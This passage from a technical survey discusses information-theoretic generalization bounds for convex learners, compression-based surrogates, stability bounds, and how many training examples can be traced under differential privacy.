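More data makes the bound useful again, but the bound needs far more data than learning does. For a learner with excess risk ε, the bound is at least of order 1/(ε√n) on the hard distribution, which falls to ε only when n reaches about 1/ε⁴. The CMI bound therefore cannot establish a rate better than n^(−1/4) over the whole class, although the true rate is n^(−1/2). The subsampling learner attains the n^(−1/4) rate up to logarithmic factors. Under strong convexity, the bound needs about 1/ε³ examples, although 1/ε would be enough to learn.

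The trade-off also limits Gaussian surrogates. If the noise level does not depend on the unknown distribution, the noisy copy is itself a learner, so it can reveal less about the training data only by becoming less accurate. This holds even though the loss is linear and lacks the kink that the bit-string problem relied on.

The same lower bounds apply to individual-sample CMI, because the test in the proof examines one pair at a time without using the rest of the table. In the convex case, Attias and colleagues state this for learners whose output lies in the ball.

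The results also restrict sample compression schemes, learners whose output depends only on k selected training examples. A support vector machine is the standard example, since a few points near the boundary determine the separating plane. Steinke and Zakynthinou proved that such a scheme has CMI of at most k·log(2n). A sample-optimal learner for the hard problem has CMI of order n, so k must be at least of order n/log n. Attias and colleagues state order n, but the inequality they cite gives only n/log n. Either bound rules out a constant k. In binary classification, by contrast, every class of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, has a compression scheme in which k does not depend on n.

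## Can better bounds or different learners escape these results?

The lower bounds apply to the information in a learner's full output. In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) argue that the failure is not inherent to CMI, because a compressed copy of the output can carry much less information and still have almost the same generalization gap.

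They multiply the d parameters by a random matrix, chosen independently of the data, which leaves only k numbers. Adding noise to these numbers gives a compressed output v. Multiplying v by the transposed matrix returns it to d dimensions and gives a surrogate w̃. Their bound is

gap of w ≤ E√(2Δ·CMI(v)/n) + (gap of w − gap of w̃).

Here CMI(v) is the information v carries about the coins for an observer who knows the table and the matrix, and Δ is the average squared difference between the surrogate's losses on the two members of a pair. The bracketed term is the distortion, which accounts for replacing w with w̃.

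In the 2024 counterexample, the loss is −L⟨w, z⟩ and every example has length at most 1. Here the projection matrix can be a single random direction, with v equal to the component of w in that direction plus noise. This surrogate needs noise in only one direction, while a Gaussian surrogate needs it in all d. Because v is one noisy number of limited size, it carries a limited amount of information however many examples there are. A single reconstruction does not resemble w, but the reconstructions average to w over the random directions, which preserves the average generalization gap because the loss is linear. This gives a bound of 8LR/√n for every learner, distribution and dimension.

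In the earlier example of 100 random vectors with a million entries each, the output is ten times their average. With L = R = 1, the ordinary CMI bound is about 2.35, the new bound is 0.8, and the true gap is 0.1.

### How far does the new bound reach?

For this loss, a two-line argument without information theory gives a better bound. Let z̄ be the average of the training examples and μ the true mean. The gap is the average of L⟨w, z̄ − μ⟩, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most LR times the average length of z̄ − μ. That average length is at most 1/√n, so every learner's gap is at most LR/√n. The new bound recovers this rate with a constant eight times larger. It shows that a CMI-type bound can handle the 2024 counterexample, but generalization there could already be explained without it.

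The same bound covers the strongly convex counterexample and Livni's squared-distance loss, because the extra terms in those losses cancel when the gap is averaged. In the strongly convex case, the bound is far from tight. The learner that minimizes training loss outputs z̄, and its gap is about 1/n. With 10,000 examples, the gap is about 0.0001, while the bound is 0.08.

Sefidgaran and colleagues also treat generalized linear losses, which need not be convex. In these losses, as in logistic regression, the parameters and the example interact only through one inner product. For these losses, the bound requires about √n dimensions and shrinks only as n^(−1/4). They note that Rademacher complexity, a classical method, seems to give n^(−1/2), and they expect a finer analysis of the distortion to close this gap.

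None of this proves the minimax rate for gradient descent over the whole convex-Lipschitz-bounded class. The results for linear and generalized linear losses hold for every learner. No result that holds for every learner can extend to the whole class, because some minimizers of the training loss generalize badly there unless n grows with d, so a proof for the whole class has to use some property of gradient descent. The results also don't cover the bit-string problem, whose loss has a separate quadratic term for each coordinate.

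The general inequality could still apply to gradient descent. Its distortion term has no absolute values, so a surrogate that ignores the data reduces it to the statement that the generalization gap is at most itself. There can therefore be no counterexample for the best choice of surrogate. But a useful bound requires a surrogate whose information and distortion are both provably small, and Sefidgaran and colleagues do not supply one for gradient descent on the whole class.

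### Earlier replies: stability and lossy compression

Wang and Mao (2023), in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, took a different route, and theirs does reach the minimax rate. They traced the failure on the one-hot problem to the factor LR, which stays the same size however little the output moves when one example changes. In its place they put a stability parameter β, the largest change in loss on any example when one training example is replaced. Their simplest bound is

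gap ≤ (√2·β/n) · Σ √I(w; zᵢ),

where I(w; zᵢ) is the information that the output carries about the i-th training example. They also define weaker notions of stability, which consider only the outputs that the algorithm actually produces and can therefore be smaller than β.

Their CMI version uses a new guessing game. The observer sees two outputs, from training sets that differ in one example, and one of the two swapped examples. The observer must say which output was trained on that example. Each guess reveals at most ln 2 nats, so the bound never exceeds √(2 ln 2)·β, or about 1.18β.

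On the one-hot problem with n = 100, β is 0.1 and the bound is at most 0.118, while the true gap is 0.1. But Wang and Mao show that the information terms do not shrink on this problem. All the improvement comes from β, and the classical stability argument already bounds the gap by β, without the factor of 1.18.

The same is true for gradient descent in general. When it takes the n² small steps used in the stability proof, β is at most 2LR/√n over the whole class, so Wang and Mao's bound is at most about 2.4LR/√n. This is the minimax rate, but it comes from the stability proof, which the information-theoretic bounds were supposed to replace.

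The information term helps when stability is poor. In the example with two opposite unit vectors, changing one training example can flip the majority and send the output to the other side of the ball, so β is 2LR. Because the output carries at most one bit, the combined bound is still of order LR/√n, but the ordinary IOMI bound is of the same order. Wang and Mao make β shrink as well by letting the radius of the ball fall as 1/√n, but this also shrinks the scale of the loss. Their examples show that one bound can cover both kinds of problem, but none is a natural problem on which stability and information each contribute part of the rate.

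The other early reply used lossy compression. In *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility*, Sefidgaran and Zaidi (2023) let the length of the compressed description depend on both the training sample and the output. According to Sefidgaran and colleagues, a lossy information bound from that work is of order 1/n on the 2023 counterexample, where the ordinary bound does not shrink. This must refer to the bit-string problem, because the true gap on the one-hot problem is about 1/√n and no valid bound there could fall as fast as 1/n.

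A crude compression is enough to escape the negative result on the bit-string problem. Gradient descent's output there has a squared length of only about 0.3/n. Replacing it with the zero vector removes all information about the data and, unlike Gaussian noise, adds no length to the output. The training loss barely changes, and the expected loss changes by about 0.15/n, which is also the size of the true generalization gap. This works because the output is close to a point that doesn't depend on the data, and it gives no general method for problems where gradient descent has to move far to learn.

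### Can an accurate learner avoid memorizing?

Sefidgaran and colleagues also use their surrogate to argue that memorization is not necessary for good generalization. For any learner on the 2024 problem and any r > 0, they construct an auxiliary algorithm that compresses the learner's output to 500r·log n dimensions, adds noise and maps the result back. The auxiliary algorithm's average generalization gap differs from the learner's by at most order n^(−r).

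No adversary can usefully trace this auxiliary algorithm, even one who knows the random matrix. If the adversary recalls a constant fraction of the training set with probability q, it also accuses at least one fresh example with probability at least q. With some fixed probability, it accuses a constant fraction of the fresh examples. The proof first shows that the CMI of the compressed output grows more slowly than n. An adversary who could reliably separate training examples from fresh ones would recover too many of the coins for the CMI to grow that slowly.

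However, a learner can have a similar gap and still have high excess risk. A learner that always outputs the zero vector has an average gap of zero, and its output contains no information about the training data. Every learner on this problem has a gap of at most 1/√n, so the zero learner matches all of their gaps to within 1/√n. But its excess risk is ‖μ‖, which is several times the allowed ε on the hard distributions. The 2024 theorem applies to learners with low excess risk, so an algorithm that only matches the gap cannot contradict it.

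The auxiliary algorithm's output also falls outside the ball of allowed parameters. Its average squared length is about d/k times that of the original output. With n = 10,000, r = 1/2 and d = n² log n, k is about 2,300, and an original output of length 1 gives an auxiliary output of length about 630. At the dimension in the published 2024 theorem, n⁴ log n, the length would be in the millions. Sefidgaran and colleagues say that this growth hides the training examples and breaks the steps of the 2024 proof that assume a bounded output. They conclude that the two results do not contradict each other.

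Attias and colleagues had already considered learners that may output any vector. For these learners they extend the loss beyond the unit ball:

f̃(w, z) = min over u in the ball of { f(u, z) + ‖w − u‖ }.

The extended loss equals the original loss inside the ball and penalizes distance from the ball outside it. It is still convex and changes at rate at most 1. If a learner is accurate under this loss, moving its output to the nearest point of the ball keeps it accurate on the original problem. The move depends only on the output, so it cannot add information about the sample. The learner's CMI is therefore at least that of an accurate learner inside the ball, which is of order 1/ε².

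So the auxiliary algorithm avoids the lower bound by being inaccurate under the extended loss, and leaving the ball would not be enough by itself. A surrogate of length 630 has an extended loss above 600, while no point in the ball has a loss above 1. Scaling the surrogate back to length 1 doesn't make it accurate, because this also divides its inner product with μ by about 630, which leaves its excess risk nearly equal to that of the zero vector.

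In an appendix, Sefidgaran and colleagues compare expected losses instead of generalization gaps. For any r < 1/2, they give a compressed algorithm whose expected loss is within order n^(−r) of the original's. But the comparison uses the linear loss with no penalty for leaving the ball, and the projection may depend on the data distribution. A learner that may depend on the distribution could ignore the sample and output the best parameters for that distribution. The claim that memorization is unnecessary therefore holds if good generalization means a small gap, but not for learners that must find nearly optimal parameters in the ball without knowing the distribution.

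### Learners that accept more error

A learner can avoid tracing by giving up some accuracy, and differential privacy guarantees this protection. *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) uses as its standard a privacy level at which changing one of the n training examples can raise the probability of any set of outputs to at most e^0.1 (about 1.11) times its original value, plus 1/n². Against such a learner, a tracer that accuses a fresh example with probability ξ recognizes at most about 1.11·ξn training examples on average. Accusing at random with the same probability would recognize ξn.

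They ask what happens to learners that are more accurate than any private learner can be. Such a learner might still reveal very little, since privacy protects every example against an adversary who knows all the others, a much stronger requirement than resisting a tracer. They study a family of geometries in which they measure both the size of the parameters and the rate of change of the loss with the p-norm. The p-norm of w is (Σ|w(i)|^p)^(1/p), which is ordinary length when p = 2.

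For p above 1 and up to 2, the best excess risk of a private learner is about 1/√n + √d/n at a constant privacy level, ignoring logarithms. Without privacy it is about 1/√n. When d exceeds n, privacy therefore raises the best excess risk to about √d/n. Above this threshold, there are private learners against which no tracer does much better than guessing. Somewhat below it, there is a problem on which every learner with excess risk ε has, for some data distribution, on the order of 1/ε² traceable examples. A learner that uses no more data than it needs has about that many examples in total, so a constant fraction of its sample is traceable.

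With n = 10,000, d = 1,000,000 and all constants set to 1, the threshold is 0.1 and the best achievable excess risk is 0.01. A learner with excess risk 0.1 can be private, but one that reaches 0.02 exposes about 2,500 of its training examples. If d were only 10,000, requiring privacy would raise the achievable excess risk very little. At d = 100 million, which is n², the threshold reaches 1 and private learners have no useful guarantee. The 2024 theorem applies in this range, with d of order n² log n, and the new result extends tracing down to dimensions not far above n.

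Privacy and tracing share a threshold because both depend on one quantity, which Voitovych and colleagues call the trace value, T. A tracer gives each example a score, scaled so that fresh examples typically score within about 1 of zero. T is the average score on training examples that some tracer can secure against any learner with excess risk ε. Up to constants, a fingerprinting argument shows that T is at least √d/(nε) on the hard problem. Several results follow:

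- Accusing every example that scores above T/2 catches a fresh example with probability of about exp(−cT²), for a constant c.
- The number of training examples above that line is at least of order n²T²/(n + d). Substituting the value of T gives 1/ε² when d is at least n.
- Privacy keeps T below a constant, because changing one example can barely alter its average score. This forces ε to be at least of order √d/n.
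- T can never exceed order √(d/n), which gives back the ordinary requirement of 1/ε² examples.

In the numerical example, T is about 1 at an excess risk of 0.1, so training examples hardly stand out. T rises to about 5 at an excess risk of 0.02 and reaches its maximum of 10 at 0.01.

The transition is sharp only up to constants and logarithms. The tracing theorem requires ε to be below √d/n by a factor of √log(1/ξ), where ξ is the false accusation rate. In the example, setting ξ to 1/n² makes this factor about 4.3, which lowers the limit on ε from 0.1 to 0.023. The informal version in the paper's introduction uses a factor of log² n, which is about 85 here and exceeds the factor of 10 between 0.1 and 0.01. At realistic sizes, the theorems can therefore leave a wide range of accuracies where they guarantee neither privacy nor tracing.

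The case p = 1 needs separate treatment because learning there takes about log(d)/ε² examples, and the general theorem guarantees only that 1/ε² of them can be traced, a fraction that shrinks as d grows. Voitovych and colleagues show that the full log(d)/ε² can be traced for learners that beat the threshold by a further factor of d^0.01 (about 1.15 for d = 1,000,000). The exponent can be any small positive number.

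They also show that a problem can require many examples without forcing the learner to reveal which ones it trained on. Suppose each example is a list of d signs, and only one unknown coordinate has a nonzero mean. Finding that coordinate with a linear loss takes about log(d)/ε² examples. But the learner that minimizes training loss outputs one of the 2d corners of the parameter set, and with enough data it almost always picks the correct one. The correct corner depends only on the distribution, so it identifies no training example. The hard problem used to show tracing has to cut off these corners, which gives the set many more corners and makes the learner's choice depend on more of the sample.

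For p above 2, nobody had established the lowest excess risk a private learner can achieve when the paper appeared. Tracing still begins when the excess risk ε falls below about (d/n²)^(1/p), again with a logarithmic correction, and it exposes on the order of 1/ε^p examples for each fixed p. When d exceeds n, this is a constant fraction of the sample that learning requires, and the same argument gives a stronger lower bound on the error of private learners than earlier work did. Voitovych and colleagues conjecture that private learners can achieve this bound, in which case privacy and tracing would again share a threshold. For the limiting case p = ∞, privacy increases excess risk by at most a constant factor, so beyond that factor there is no range of accuracies that only non-private learners can reach.

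### Why classification is different

In binary classification, failure of privacy does not imply that many training examples can be traced. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Voitovych and colleagues state that, for any class with finite VC dimension, a suitably chosen learner limits the number of traceable examples to the order of the VC dimension times log² n, where n is the number of training examples. The limit cannot hold for every learner, because a classifier could store its whole training set in its description. With a VC dimension of 1 and a million training examples, the limit is about 190 examples, up to a constant factor.

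Some of these classes have no private learner, such as thresholds on an infinite ordered set, which label a point positive if it lies at or above a cut-off. This class has VC dimension 1, and the bound on the number of traceable examples holds for it without the log² n factor, so that number stays bounded as n grows. For example, when some threshold fits the data, a simple learner can place the cut-off at the smallest positive training example. The output reveals that one example exactly, but any larger positive point fits the output equally well whether or not it was in the training set.
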